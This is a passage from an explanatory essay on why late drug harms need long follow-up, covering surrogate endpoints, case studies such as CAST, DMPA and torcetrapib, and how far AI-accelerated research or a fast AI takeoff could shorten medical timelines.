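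The commentary also relies on how quickly regulators withdraw bad drugs. For drugs that Health Canada approved from 1990 to 2009, the median time to withdrawal was 3.48 years, as of 2014. By then, a drug approved in 2009 had been approved for only about five years, so the figure left out any slower withdrawals. Asbestos registers have the same problem. *Malignant mesothelioma in construction workers*, which covers the Apulia region of Italy, reports an average latency of 43.9 years, but an average of only 15.5 years for eight patients first exposed between 1991 and 2000, because those with longer latencies had not yet fallen ill.

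Some withdrawn drugs took much longer to come under suspicion. *Post-marketing withdrawal of anti-obesity medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* found a median of ten years between a drug's launch and the first report of the harm, and 38 years in the slowest case, though the gap shortened over time. Cremieux treats the weak evidence behind many withdrawals as a sign of caution. In *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, 72% of withdrawals rested on anecdotal reports. This suggests that regulators act on little proof, but it also means that the system depends heavily on doctors connecting an illness with a drug, which they are much less likely to do when the illness is common and appears 15 years later.

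Wide use of a drug can reveal little when surveillance is weak, as happened with depot medroxyprogesterone acetate (DMPA), an injectable contraceptive sold as Depo-Provera. About 74 million women use it each year, according to Roland, Froelich and Weill (2025) in *Medroxyprogesterone acetate and meningioma*. Evidence now links long use to meningioma, a usually benign tumour of the membranes around the brain. In a French study, women who had used DMPA for at least a year had about 5.6 times the odds of a meningioma needing surgery, but the study included only 20 such women. A much larger American study found a 68% increase in the odds, while *Hormonal contraceptives and the risk of meningioma*, based on Swedish registers, again found more than a fivefold increase.

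Seven small Indonesian studies had already looked at hormonal contraceptives and meningioma, several at DMPA specifically, but Roland and colleagues say other researchers had somewhat overlooked them. Indonesia has about 17 million users, more than any other country. Brain scans are harder to get in many of the places where women use DMPA most, so many tumours there probably go undiagnosed. The French researchers had far fewer users to study, but they had national health records that linked prescriptions to operations.

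The absolute risk is small. *Exogenous Hormones and Their Clinical Implications* cites an estimate of one extra meningioma for every 1,152 users, so the case does not refute Cremieux's claim about severe harm to most users. It does show that the lack of a widely recognized warning, even with tens of millions of users a year, was poor evidence against a several-fold increase in a rare tumour. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA adds brain tumor warning to Depo-Provera label* reports that regulators in Europe, Canada and South Africa added warnings in 2024. The FDA rejected a first request for a label change that year and approved a warning in December 2025.

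## Can other evidence replace part of the wait?

Before any patient reaches ten years after treatment, researchers can look for evidence of a drug's long-term harm by measuring early changes in the body, studying people treated long ago, comparing people who inherited different genes, or testing animals that age quickly. These substitutes depend on waiting that someone has already done, on an assumption about cause and effect, or on both.

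### Surrogate endpoints

A *surrogate endpoint* is an early measurement that researchers use in place of a later outcome that matters to the patient. Suppose a drug moves some marker, such as blood pressure, by an amount m. Its effect on the later outcome is then

change in log hazard = b × m + d

where b is how much the log hazard changes for each unit of movement in the marker, and d is everything the drug does to the hazard by other routes. A short trial can measure m. To estimate b, researchers need earlier studies that recorded the marker and then ran long enough to see the outcome. For a new drug, they usually have to assume that d is small.

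Bone density shows how much work it takes to estimate b. Osteoporosis drugs are meant to prevent fractures, and companies used to test them by counting those fractures. IFP's *Proxy Praxis*, a series on surrogate endpoints from an American policy institute, reports that such trials typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people, often run three to five years or more, and cost more than $500 million.

In 2013, academics started a project called SABRE to find out whether trials could use bone density scans instead of counting fractures. Vilaca, Schini and colleagues (2024), in *The relationship between treatment-related changes in total hip BMD*, used the records of 122,235 people in 22 placebo-controlled trials, with median follow-up of between 12 and 100 months. They plotted each trial as a point on a graph, with the difference between the drug and placebo groups in hip density change on the horizontal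 axis and the drug's reduction in fractures on the vertical axis. The table gives the results for density after 24 months, based on 14 or 15 of the trials.

| Type of fracture | r² | 95% confidence interval | Density gain over placebo that predicts fewer fractures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spine | 0.73 | 0.33 to 0.84 | 1.43% |
| Other than spine | 0.53 | 0.11 to 0.72 | 2.13% |
| Hip | 0.41 | 0.02 to 0.65 | 3.07% |

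Here r² is the share of the variation in fracture reduction between trials that is explained by density. Researchers often aim for an r² of at least 0.65, and of these three fracture types, only spinal fractures have one that high. The intervals are wide because each trial supplies only one data point. Enrolling ten times as many women in each trial would have made each point more precise but added no new points. To test whether density works as a surrogate across different drugs, researchers need many trials, each long enough for fractures to occur.

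The trials had already followed these women, and doctors had been measuring bone density since the 1980s, but SABRE still took 12 years. The team spent about five years collecting and analysing trial records from companies and research groups, and the next seven in regulatory review. The FDA (2025) qualified the measure in December 2025 for trials in postmenopausal women with osteoporosis who are at risk of fracture. IFP blames the delay on scattered data, a budget of only about $2 million, and a slow and opaque review. More staff, money and cooperation could have removed much of it. But for a newly discovered marker, researchers would first have to run the trials, and IFP expects validation to take several decades under the current system.

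In return, companies get much smaller trials. IFP cites estimates of 500 to 1,000 patients and less than 18 months. However, the FDA qualified the change in density after 24 months, so the trials may save less time than those estimates suggest.

### What bone density leaves out

In a four-year trial of 202 women with osteoporosis, sodium fluoride raised median bone density in the lower spine by 35% more than placebo did. The women on fluoride had 163 new spinal fractures, compared with 136 on placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also had 72 fractures elsewhere, compared with 24 on placebo. According to IFP, fluoride changes the chemistry of the bone mineral, which makes bone denser but more brittle. In the formula above, m was large and favourable, but d outweighed it.

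IFP argues that fluoride was exceptional because nearly all other osteoporosis drugs act on the cells that build or break down bone. It also argues that today's animal tests would stop a drug like fluoride before it reached patients. This is a reasonable defence of relying on bone density for familiar kinds of drug. Kawaguchi (2026), in *Rethinking bone quality after FDA qualification of total hip BMD*, points out that a drug with a new mechanism may need additional evidence, and that bone density cannot replace safety data.

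Merck's drug odanacatib shows why safety needs separate data from benefits. In a trial of about 16,000 women, it roughly halved fractures of the spine and hip. But 136 women on the drug had strokes, compared with 104 on placebo, and Merck abandoned it. The combined count of heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths did not differ significantly after a median of three years (273 women on the drug against 245 on placebo), but it did after an extension that followed many of the women for up to five years (401 against 343). The extra cases may have mattered as much as the extra time, so a larger trial might also have shown the difference.

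In a trial designed around bone density, with 500 women in each group for two years and the same stroke rates, researchers would have expected about six strokes with odanacatib and four with placebo. They would have seen an excellent result for density and no sign of a problem. Relying on surrogates for benefit can therefore leave regulators knowing less about harm, unless someone keeps following patients after approval.

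Researchers could also look for a surrogate for the late harm itself. Such a surrogate would be harder to validate, because they would need several earlier treatments that had caused the same harm, with early measurements from the people who took them.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Heart attack survivors who have frequent extra heartbeats starting in the lower chambers of the heart are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress these extra beats, so they seemed likely to prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether they did.

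The researchers gave the drugs or placebo only to patients whose extra beats the drugs had already suppressed, so every patient in the comparison had responded well by the surrogate measure. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. Most of the excess deaths were from the heart rhythm disturbances that the drugs were supposed to prevent.

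The extra beats did predict death in untreated patients, but it was a mistake to assume that removing them would remove the danger and that the drugs had no other important effects. A larger study of the extra beats would not have revealed this mistake, because the drugs did suppress them.

CAST exposed the mistake within a year because the deaths came quickly. If the drugs had not started killing people until year eight, a trial would have needed more than eight years to show that the surrogate was misleading. Validating a surrogate for a late outcome takes at least as long as waiting for that outcome once. After that, the surrogate saves time only in testing later drugs that work in a similar way.

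### Biomarkers of ageing

The longest waits are in research on ageing, where a trial that counted deaths might take decades. Many researchers hope to use *epigenetic clocks* instead. These formulas estimate a person's biological age, risk of death or rate of ageing from chemical tags on DNA, whose pattern changes over a lifetime. The estimate requires only a single blood sample.

A 2026 paper applied 16 aging clocks to 51 studies of treatments and lifestyle changes, according to the abstract reproduced in Fight Aging!'s *What Can Be Learned About Aging Clocks from Existing Clinical Trial Data*. *Comparing the Responsiveness of Epigenetic Aging Biomarkers*, a report on the same research, reports that the clocks DunedinPACE and PCGrimAge responded most strongly and consistently but still need validation as surrogate endpoints.

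To replace part of the wait, an ageing clock has to respond to treatment, it has to predict illness or death in people who receive no treatment, and the change a treatment produces in the clock has to match the change it later produces in health. The extra heartbeats in CAST met the first two requirements but failed the third. SABRE could test the third for bone density because it had many trials that recorded fractures. To test it for an ageing clock, researchers would need a similar collection of trials in which some treatments had delayed illness or death and others had not.

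Recent trials can supply early measurements for such a collection. *Effects of daily multivitamin–multimineral and cocoa extract supplementation on epigenetic aging clocks* (2026) describes a study, part of the large randomized trial COSMOS, that tested whether the supplements changed five clocks over two years. Two years is long enough to see whether a clock changes, but researchers also need to know what happens to the participants later, and whether other treatments show the same pattern, to tell whether the change means anything.

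Ageing clocks also depend on long follow-up. Marella, Ryan and colleagues (2026) explain in *An epigenetic speedometer to measure Pace of Aging* that existing measures of the pace of ageing come from the Dunedin study, which followed people born in a single year through midlife and kept almost all of them in the study. A blood test can now give a quick result partly because researchers examined those people for decades.

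Even a fully validated ageing clock would be poor at detecting a rare late harm. If a drug slowed ageing in general but gave one user in 1,000 a brain tumour after ten years, the average reading would still look good.

### People exposed years ago

If people took a drug ten years ago, researchers can look for late harms in their existing records, which may take months instead of a decade. Including more of these patients helps, because twice as many patients with ten-year records provide twice as many person-years in the tenth year.

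CAST raised the question of whether flecainide was safe for people who had been taking it for a different problem, fast rhythms that start above the lower chambers of the heart. *Narrow therapeutic index drugs*, a review, describes a comparison of 236 such patients with 154 patients from a heart rhythm clinic. Survival over six years did not differ significantly between the two groups, and finding this out did not require starting a new six-year study.

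The review concludes that the excess deaths in CAST cannot be extrapolated to these patients. That is reasonable for an excess as large as the one in CAST, but the groups were too small to rule out a smaller one. If 10% of the clinic patients died within six years, about 20% of the flecainide patients would have had to die for the comparison to have an 80% chance of showing a significant difference. The patients were also not randomly assigned, so the clinic patients may have been sicker to begin with, which would hide harm caused by flecainide.

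Old exposures also have to resemble the new one closely enough to indicate its risk. For example, the CJD cases among American children who received growth hormone in the 1960s were a poor guide to the risk after the purification step introduced in 1977.

Researchers can at least learn from a related exposure which harms to look for. Halstead and others had reason to suspect Dengvaxia because some second infections with natural dengue are severe, but they could not tell from those infections how often a vaccinated child would be harmed. A drug that acts in an entirely new way may have no earlier users and no closely related drug, so researchers may lack this evidence when they most want it.

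### Inherited variants

Inherited gene variants can stand in for past exposure to a drug, even when nobody has taken it. Many drugs work by blocking a protein, and some people inherit a variant that makes the same protein less active, so they have lived with a weak version of the drug's effect since conception. *Mendelian randomization* compares their health with that of people who lack the variant. Because each parent passes on one of their two copies of a gene more or less at random, the comparison resembles a randomized trial that began before birth.

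The simplest calculation divides the variant's effect on the outcome by its effect on the marker:

b = (log hazard ratio for carriers) / (change in the marker in carriers)

This estimate of b is trustworthy only if the variant affects the outcome through that protein alone, and if carriers and non-carriers do not differ for another reason, such as ancestry.

The best-known success involves PCSK9, a protein that limits how much LDL cholesterol the liver can clear from the blood. In 2006, Jonathan Cohen and colleagues reported on Americans followed for about 15 years. About 3% of the white participants carried a variant of the PCSK9 gene that lowered LDL cholesterol by roughly 15%, and these carriers had about half the usual rate of coronary heart disease. Companies then developed drugs that block PCSK9, including evolocumab. In a trial of 27,564 patients published in 2017, evolocumab lowered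 LDL cholesterol by 59% and cut major cardiovascular events by 15% over a median of 2.2 years.

The genetic evidence showed the right direction long before the trial did, but it would have been a poor guide to the size of the effect over two years. If every 1% reduction in LDL cholesterol had the same proportional effect as in the carriers, a 59% reduction should have prevented more than 90% of events. The most likely reason for most of the gap between that figure and the trial's result is that carriers have had lower cholesterol all their lives, while the patients had it for two years after decades of damage. The same difference in timing can mislead researchers about harms. A body that has lacked a protein since conception may have adapted in ways that a 60-year-old's cannot. A variant may also cause harm only during childhood, which a drug for older adults would not cause.

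Studying variants also cannot detect effects of the drug molecule that do not involve its target. Torcetrapib blocked CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol between particles in the blood. In a trial of 15,067 patients, it raised HDL cholesterol by 72% and lowered LDL cholesterol by 25%, which looked encouraging. But 93 patients on the drug died, compared with 59 in the control group, and Pfizer stopped the trial in December 2006.

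Torcetrapib had also raised blood pressure by about 5 mmHg and increased aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt. People with inherited variants that reduce CETP do not have higher blood pressure, and later CETP drugs did not raise it as much. So the effect on blood pressure probably came from torcetrapib itself rather than from blocking CETP. A genetic study of any size could have missed it, because inherited variants don't reproduce a drug's unrelated effects. For the same reason, no study of growth hormone genes could have shown that some batches of the hormone carried CJD.

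### Animals, higher doses and sicker volunteers

Rats live for two or three years, so researchers can observe a whole lifetime of treatment in less time than many human trials take. Some animal models are very good. In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, Teslo credits a rat model of osteoporosis with helping drugs for that disease succeed in 83.7% of final-stage trials, compared with 57.8% across all diseases. But she adds that most animal results do not carry over to people. Success in those trials also mainly reflects whether a drug works, not whether it causes harm ten years later.

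Animal evidence of a late harm can even reduce what researchers learn from people. Vilaca and colleagues note that trials of osteoporosis drugs that imitate parathyroid hormone lasted less than two years because animals had developed bone cancer. Stopping early protected the volunteers, but the trials could not show whether people would develop the cancer later. The FDA put a prominent warning on the first of these drugs, teriparatide, when approving it in 2002, and removed the warning in 2020 after long experience in patients had not shown a clear increase in the cancer.

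Higher doses can make a harm more common and perhaps quicker to appear, but they can also cause harms that the normal dose does not. Haguenauer, Shea and colleagues (2000) concluded in *Fluoride for treating postmenopausal osteoporosis* that raising the fluoride dose increased stomach problems and fractures outside the spine without reducing spinal fractures. A researcher who had data only from the highest dose would not know how much of that harm to expect at a lower one.

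Older or sicker volunteers have more of the relevant events, so researchers can get an answer sooner. CAST was quick because all its patients had survived a heart attack and had frequent extra heartbeats. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, argues that doctors later applied CAST's findings too readily to people with quite different heart conditions. A trial in older volunteers can also miss a slow harm, because people who are 80 may die of something else before it appears.

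### Combining the evidence

Researchers can usually combine these substitutes. In *E-Synthesis*, De Pretis, Landes and Osimani (2019) propose a method for combining laboratory findings, trials and observational studies into one probability that a drug causes a given harm. They start with a prior probability and update it with each report, using Bayes' rule. They weight each report based on scores for qualities such as sample size, duration, randomization, blinding and funding source.

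De Pretis and colleagues demonstrate their method by estimating the probability that paracetamol causes asthma. They picked a few studies for illustration and warn against taking the resulting numbers seriously. They start with a probability of 1%, which laboratory evidence about possible mechanisms raises to 1.98%. They then add a randomized trial that compared paracetamol with ibuprofen in 27,065 children for four weeks and found no significant difference in hospital admissions for asthma or bronchiolitis. They put the chance of such a result at 0.325 if paracetamol causes asthma and 0.91 if it doesn't. Dividing 0.325 by 0.91 gives 0.36, and multiplying the odds of harm by 0.36 lowers the probability to 0.72%.

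This is a large drop for a four-week trial. De Pretis and colleagues say that a short study without signs of harm is very weak evidence of safety, but their illustrative formula averages the scores, so the trial's top score for sample size partly made up for its lowest possible score for duration. A top score for duration would have lowered the final probability only a little further, to about 0.55%.

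A small change would fix this. Let q be the chance that the harm, if real, would have begun to show within the study's follow-up. If it would not have, a harmful drug looks the same as a harmless one, so

P(no difference, if harmful) = q × 0.325 + (1 − q) × 0.91

| Chance that a real harm would show within four weeks (q) | Probability of harm after the trial |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.72% |
| 50% | 1.35% |
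| 10% | 1.86% |
| 0% | 1.98%, unchanged |

With q at zero, the trial makes no difference whether it has 27,065 children or 27 million.

The next study in the example was much longer, following at least 9,400 mothers and children until the children were up to 42 months old. Frequent use of paracetamol in late pregnancy was associated with about twice the odds of wheezing at 30 to 42 months, which raised the probability from 0.72% to 15.3%. The study also differed from the trial in that these children were exposed in the womb, whereas those in the trial took the drug themselves. After nine more studies, the probability reached 71.6%. This result depends heavily on the starting probability. If it is 0.1% instead of 1%, the same evidence raises it to only 20%.

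A framework like this shows the assumptions behind a safety judgement, which is useful because evidence on late harms is usually mixed, but it cannot supply q. For a familiar kind of drug, researchers can estimate q from patients already followed for long enough. For a new mechanism, they have to make an assumption about how the harm would develop, and they may not discover a mistake until patients reach the later years.

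## How much of a medical timeline could AI-run research shorten?

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, predicts that AI will let researchers make 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in 5 to 10 years. He expects nearly all natural infectious diseases to be preventable or treatable by the end of that period. He also thinks cancer deaths could fall by 95% or more and human lifespan could double to about 150 years.

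The 5 to 10 years begin when "powerful AI" exists, which Amodei thought could happen as early as 2026. He means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and runs as millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The copies would design experiments, run them through laboratory robots or human assistants, and analyse the data.

### Where the forecast comes from

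Amodei argues that a handful of discoveries, perhaps one a year, account for more than half of the progress in biology. Many are new tools, such as CRISPR gene editing. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. Amodei infers that more and better researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. Many discoveries do not depend on one another, so separate teams could work on them at the same time.

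He expects some parts of research to speed up more than others, because cells and animals develop at their own pace and researchers often have to learn from one experiment before they can design the next. He therefore expects an "unavoidable constant delay", with "massive parallelism" perhaps possible on top of it. He is very sceptical that a hundred years of progress could fit into one year, but he is open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten. Both scenarios involve progress at 100 times the normal pace or more, but his views are consistent if each project has a fixed delay of a year or more and there is almost no limit on how many projects can run at once.

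Amodei also acknowledges that studies of long-term outcomes in people can take decades. In a footnote on doubling the human lifespan, he writes that even if researchers achieve it, "we may not know it yet within the study time frame". Late harms from any of the treatments he expects may likewise be unknown by then.

He was less cautious at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*, he reasoned that if AI can fit a century of biology into five to ten years, and doubling the lifespan would otherwise take a century, AI may be able to double it in five to ten years. The conclusion does not follow if part of that century would be spent waiting to see how long people live.

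Some evidence would arrive quickly. Suppose 5% of untreated 80-year-olds die each year, and a drug cuts that rate by 90%. In a one-year trial with 1,000 people in each group, about 50 would die without the drug and 5 with it, so the benefit would be obvious. But even after ten years the survivors would only be 90, and nobody would know whether the drug could keep them alive to 150 or what other effects it might have before then.

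Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, made a similar forecast in a 2025 television interview, saying that AI might help cure all disease "within the next decade or so". The LessWrong post *…it will actually be possible to cure most human disease*, which quotes him, argues that if AI could design, run and interpret experiments better than the best scientists, there would be no good way to set an upper bound on the speed of biomedical science. That may be true of finding treatments, but observing their effects on patients ten years later would still take ten years.

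### Could clinical trials take one year?

Amodei blames much of the slowness of clinical trials on drugs that barely work, which need large studies to show whether they are worth taking. He points out that regulators approved mRNA COVID vaccines in nine months, and he thinks about two months would arguably have been enough. His forecast allows for a delay of about a year for each drug, from start to finish.

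The subject came up again in February 2026, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Amodei. Teslo quotes Amodei as saying then that trials would take one year, but in the transcript published by the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel says "suppose it takes a year". Amodei says only that trials will go "much faster than we're used to, but not infinitely fast". The misquotation does not undermine Teslo's reply, because Amodei had already given a figure of about one year in his essay.

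Teslo replies that improving a trial's chance of success does not necessarily make it faster. About 90% of drugs that enter clinical trials fail, and AI might lower that share by designing better drugs. But researchers still have to recruit patients, and it still takes time for patients' bodies to process a drug and for side effects to develop. She adds that the most important outcomes in chronic diseases, such as disability and organ failure, take years to appear.

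Amodei's argument is stronger than this reply suggests, because a more effective drug can need a much smaller trial. Suppose 10% of untreated patients die within a year. A trial needs about 15,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit of a drug that prevents a tenth of those deaths, but only about 110 in each group if the drug prevents nine-tenths of them. Researchers could recruit the smaller groups far more quickly and might also be able to stop the trial early. Teslo acknowledges in a footnote that trials can stop early for overwhelming benefit, but does not consider this a general solution.

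A smaller trial also provides less evidence about harm. If none of the 110 treated patients had a serious reaction, the true risk could still be as high as about 2.7% by the rule of three. A very effective drug could therefore reach the market with less safety data than a mediocre one.

In the interview, Amodei worries that AI will discover drugs faster than regulators can process them. He suggests a lighter approval process because he expects the safety and efficacy of many new drugs to be "really crisp and clear". Efficacy could well be clear after a year, but safety could be clear only for that year. With Dengvaxia, for example, the extra hospital admissions appeared only in the third year.

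The length of trials can also affect which treatments companies develop. Teslo cites a 2015 study comparing research on blood cancers and solid tumours. The FDA had relied on short-term surrogate endpoints in about 92% of its approvals for blood cancers, but in only about half of those for solid tumours. Blood cancers attracted 112% more private research investment, which the study attributed to how soon companies could bring drugs to market. If AI made drugs much cheaper to discover but did not shorten follow-up, companies would have a strong incentive to favour drugs that show a benefit early. Those drugs might reach patients sooner, but companies would have no similar commercial reason to study harms ten years later.

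### A formula for research time

Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, propose a simple formula:

total research time = (compressible time / acceleration) + non-compressible time

*Non-compressible time* is the part of a research project whose length is set by a biological process rather than by labour or computing. For example, a researcher studying how a tumour grows in a mouse has to wait for the tumour to grow. The rest of the project is compressible time.

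Hebenstreit and colleagues collected 20 estimates from 16 publications to choose acceleration factors. They settled on a factor of two for current AI tools. For highly advanced future systems, they used 100 for cognitive work, such as analysing data and writing papers, and 25 for physical laboratory work. They applied these factors to a hypothetical three-year project.

| Part of the project | Without AI | With current AI | With maximum acceleration |
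|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive work | 24 months | 12 months | 0.24 months |
| Compressible laboratory work | 9 months | 4.5 months | 0.36 months |
| Biological waiting time | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| Total | 36 months | 19.5 months | 3.6 months |

Maximum acceleration makes the project ten times as fast. The three months of biological waiting are 8% of the original project but 83% of the accelerated one. Even if all the other work took no time, the project would be only 12 times as fast.

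Some of the factors also measure output rather than the time that one experiment takes. In one study that Hebenstreit and colleagues cite, an automated chemistry system handled 16 samples at once and completed 688 experiments in eight days. Each experiment would have taken about half a day by hand, so output rose roughly fortyfold. But if the system ran day and night with all 16 places full, each experiment still took about four and a half hours, or about half a working day. Nearly all of the gain came from running experiments side by side and through the night. A chemist who needed each result before planning the next experiment would therefore benefit very little, even though the system would greatly speed up work on 688 separate questions.

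Hebenstreit and colleagues also asked eight senior biomedical researchers how the maximum speed-up factors would apply to projects they had led, which had lasted six years on average. Seven of the eight considered the factor for carrying out experiments too high, and seven thought the same about generating hypotheses. All seven who answered the question about designing experiments considered that factor too high as well. The researchers found large speed-ups more plausible for ethics approval and writing papers.

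Eight people are a very small sample, and they might underestimate a technology that does not yet exist. Their doubts about hypotheses and experiment design could easily prove wrong, since both are cognitive work, but it is harder to dismiss their doubts about carrying out experiments. One researcher mentioned a study that measured an effect three months after treatment, and greater intelligence would not have shortened that wait.

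The formula describes research as scientists do it now. Hebenstreit and colleagues deliberately leave out the possibility that simulations could replace biological experiments. Amodei hopes this replacement would reduce the number of rounds of clinical trials.

### Discovering a treatment, showing its benefit and excluding late harm

The formula can give very different answers for the same treatment, depending on what researchers want to know. Suppose that without AI, a new treatment takes eight years of compressible work before the first patients receive it. The table shows the time from the start of the project to each of four results.

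| Result | Without AI | Tenfold acceleration | Hundredfold acceleration | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment ready for patients | 8 years | 0.8 years | 1 month | No limit in the formula |
| Benefit shown after 1 year of treatment | 9 years | 1.8 years | 1.1 years | 9 times |
| Benefit shown after 3 years of treatment | 11 years | 3.8 years | 3.1 years | 3.7 times |
| Ten years of safety follow-up | 18 years | 10.8 years | 10.1 years | 1.8 times |

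In the bottom row, AI that works ten times as fast saves more than seven years. Another tenfold increase saves only about nine months more. The overall speed-up stays below 1.8, which is 18 years divided by the 10 years of follow-up, because the remaining work always takes some time. Ten years is only an example. Researchers could detect a harm with a two-year latency much sooner, but might need 20 years for a harm like that caused by DES.

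The other figures overstate how much time AI could save because they are based on the assumption that all eight years of preparation can shrink. Some of that time would go on animal studies, which have their own biological delays. Other parts depend on institutions. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite average waits of 50 to 138 days for ethics approval. AI could prepare the paperwork in minutes, but that would not make a committee meet sooner. Changing the rules might help more. Teslo describes an Australian system in which most early trials can start once an ethics committee has approved them and the developer has notified the regulator. People in the industry told her that trial sites there can begin giving drugs to patients about twice as fast as in the United States.

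Discovering drugs faster does not show that researchers can rule out late harms faster. Hebenstreit and colleagues report that a company used AI to develop a drug for pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs. The company said it went from discovery to a candidate ready for preclinical testing in 18 months, instead of the usual five or six years or more. This is a large improvement, but no patient had taken the drug at that stage, so the company did not yet know whether it worked in people, let alone whether it was safe ten years later.

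In every column of the table, nine years pass between showing a one-year benefit and completing ten years of safety follow-up. AI would leave that gap unchanged for a single drug, but it could greatly increase the number of drugs in the gap at any one time. If regulators approve 50 new medicines a year, about 500 will have been on the market for less than ten years. If they approve 500 a year, the number will rise to about 5,000.

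Amodei's "compressed 21st century" would be an extreme example. If new treatments arrived evenly over an ordinary century, 90% of them would have been in use for at least ten years by its end. If the same treatments arrived evenly over a decade, none would have been in use for longer than ten years, and the average time in use would be five. Doctors would have a century's worth of treatments to choose from but would know far less about their long-term effects than doctors at the end of an ordinary century.

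### What parallel research can save

Running many long studies at once can still save decades, because researchers may need several attempts to find a safe version of a treatment. Suppose each version has a 70% chance of causing a serious harm that researchers can detect only after ten years. If they test one version at a time until they find a safe one, they will need 3.3 attempts on average, or about 33 years. If they instead test ten versions at once, each in a separate group of patients, there is a 97% chance that at least one version will have caused no such harm after ten years.

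This is probably the best case for "massive parallelism" in long-term safety research. AI could design the ten versions and manage the ten trials, and faster analysis could help researchers recognize the first cases of harm. But testing a hundred versions at once would still take ten years, and it would expose more people to harm because about 70 of the versions would be dangerous. Testing one version at a time would harm the patients in only two or three failed studies on average.

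The calculation also assumes that the versions fail independently. If all ten drugs block the same protein, and blocking it for years causes cancer, all ten will fail. Researchers would then have to wait ten years before starting on a different approach. They could reduce that risk by choosing versions that work in very different ways, but they can't know in advance which differences will matter.

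### A medical calendar for a fast takeoff

The September 2026 paper *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* by Chan, Winter and colleagues examines how quickly AI research could accelerate if AI systems did it themselves. Its estimates are for AI research, not medicine, but they give an idea of how short a fast takeoff could be.

Chan and colleagues report that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI will be able to automate months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. They also estimate that, once AI systems reach expert level, a single leading developer's computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. If AI did all of the research, progress could become ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half.

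That last figure comes from a simple model of a feedback loop. Better software currently doubles the efficiency of AI training about every 4.5 months. In the model, each doubling makes the automated workforce more productive, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long. After nine doublings, which take about 17 months, progress that would take a year at today's pace would take about five weeks.

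The estimate assumes that nothing else slows the research and that each improvement keeps making the next one easier. Chan and colleagues draw on data from three areas of AI research. In two of them, the uncertainty range includes values at which progress would fade instead of accelerating.

Chan and colleagues say "we lack direct evidence" on how much slow processes could hold back AI research. Training a leading AI model can take three months or more, much longer than the five weeks in which the forecasting model predicts a year's progress. Developers might get around this by improving an existing model instead of training a new one. But medical researchers who change a drug can't count years of follow-up on earlier versions as follow-up on the new one. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that advances in biology might depend on slower feedback from the real world. They add that even AI that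 generally outperforms people might not speed up technology much, because scientific experiments take time.

Even if the 17-month estimate is right, a patient who receives a new treatment on the first day will have only 17 months of follow-up when progress reaches ten times its current pace. Millions of AI researchers could study the patient's records by then, but the records would contain nothing from month 18 or later.

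Most treatments developed during a takeoff would have even less follow-up, because discovering them also takes time. Suppose a takeoff lasts two years, the first new treatment reaches patients after six months, and developers then replace each version with a better one every six months.

| Version | First patients treated | Longest follow-up when the takeoff ends | First ten-year results |
|---|---|---|---|
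| 1 | Month 6 | 18 months | 8.5 years after the takeoff |
| 2 | Month 12 | 12 months | 9 years after the takeoff |
| 3 | Month 18 | 6 months | 9.5 years after the takeoff |
| 4 | Month 24 | None | 10 years after the takeoff |

Only the first two versions could have the year-long safety data that the E1 guideline recommends for long-term medicines. Within each version, patients who started later than the first patients would have even less follow-up.

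### When new versions keep replacing old ones

If developers kept replacing the treatment every six months after the takeoff, no patient would have started the current version more than six months earlier. Ten-year results for the first version would arrive just as doctors began to prescribe the 21st.

Those results might still be useful. If the first version caused cancer by blocking a protein, any later version that blocked the same protein might cause it too. But if the harm came from another property of the drug, as torcetrapib's effect on blood pressure probably did, later versions might be safe. Ten years of good results with the first version also could not rule out harm from a change that developers made in the 15th.

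Replacing drugs frequently would have one safety advantage. If a drug caused harm by building up in the body, six months might be too short for much of it to accumulate. But if all the versions shared the harmful property, the damage would keep accumulating as patients switched from one to the next.

Switching would also make it harder to find the cause of a late harm. Suppose a patient took every version in turn and developed a tumour eight years after the first dose. By then, she would have taken about 16 versions, and any of the earlier ones could have caused it. If every other patient had switched on the same dates, comparing their records would not reveal which version caused the tumour, however many patients there were.

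Developers could make the evidence much clearer by randomizing when patients switch versions and by continuing to follow people who stopped treatment after a single version. AI systems could do much of the tracking. But to learn what ten years of continuous use does, some patients would have to keep taking the first version for that long. They might be reluctant to do that while everyone else moved on to 20 newer versions that seemed to work better.

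## Could simulation or later repair make the wait unnecessary?

No trial can record year ten before year ten, but two advances might make this limit matter less. Advanced AI might simulate a patient's next ten years in an afternoon, using knowledge of how the body works that the proof about follow-up leaves out. Medicine might also improve so quickly that doctors could undo a late harm by the time it appeared, which would make the missing records less important. Both possibilities are consistent with the statistics.

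### An argument on the Effective Altruism Forum

In March 2026, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller posted *Artificial Superintelligence is not going to magically cure all diseases* on the Effective Altruism Forum. He argued that AI companies trained their language and art models on billions of examples, but that no comparable dataset describes human bodies in molecular detail. Developers could also improve those models quickly because people can judge a picture or an answer almost at once. Feedback on a treatment for ageing would take years or decades and would have to cover thousands of possible side effects.

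A commenter conceded that even a superintelligent AI could not run long human trials in the usual way, but suggested that it might learn a lot from trillions of experiments on tiny laboratory chips and from short-lived animals such as nematode worms. It might also simulate biology from first principles and so "run the equivalent of decades long human trials".

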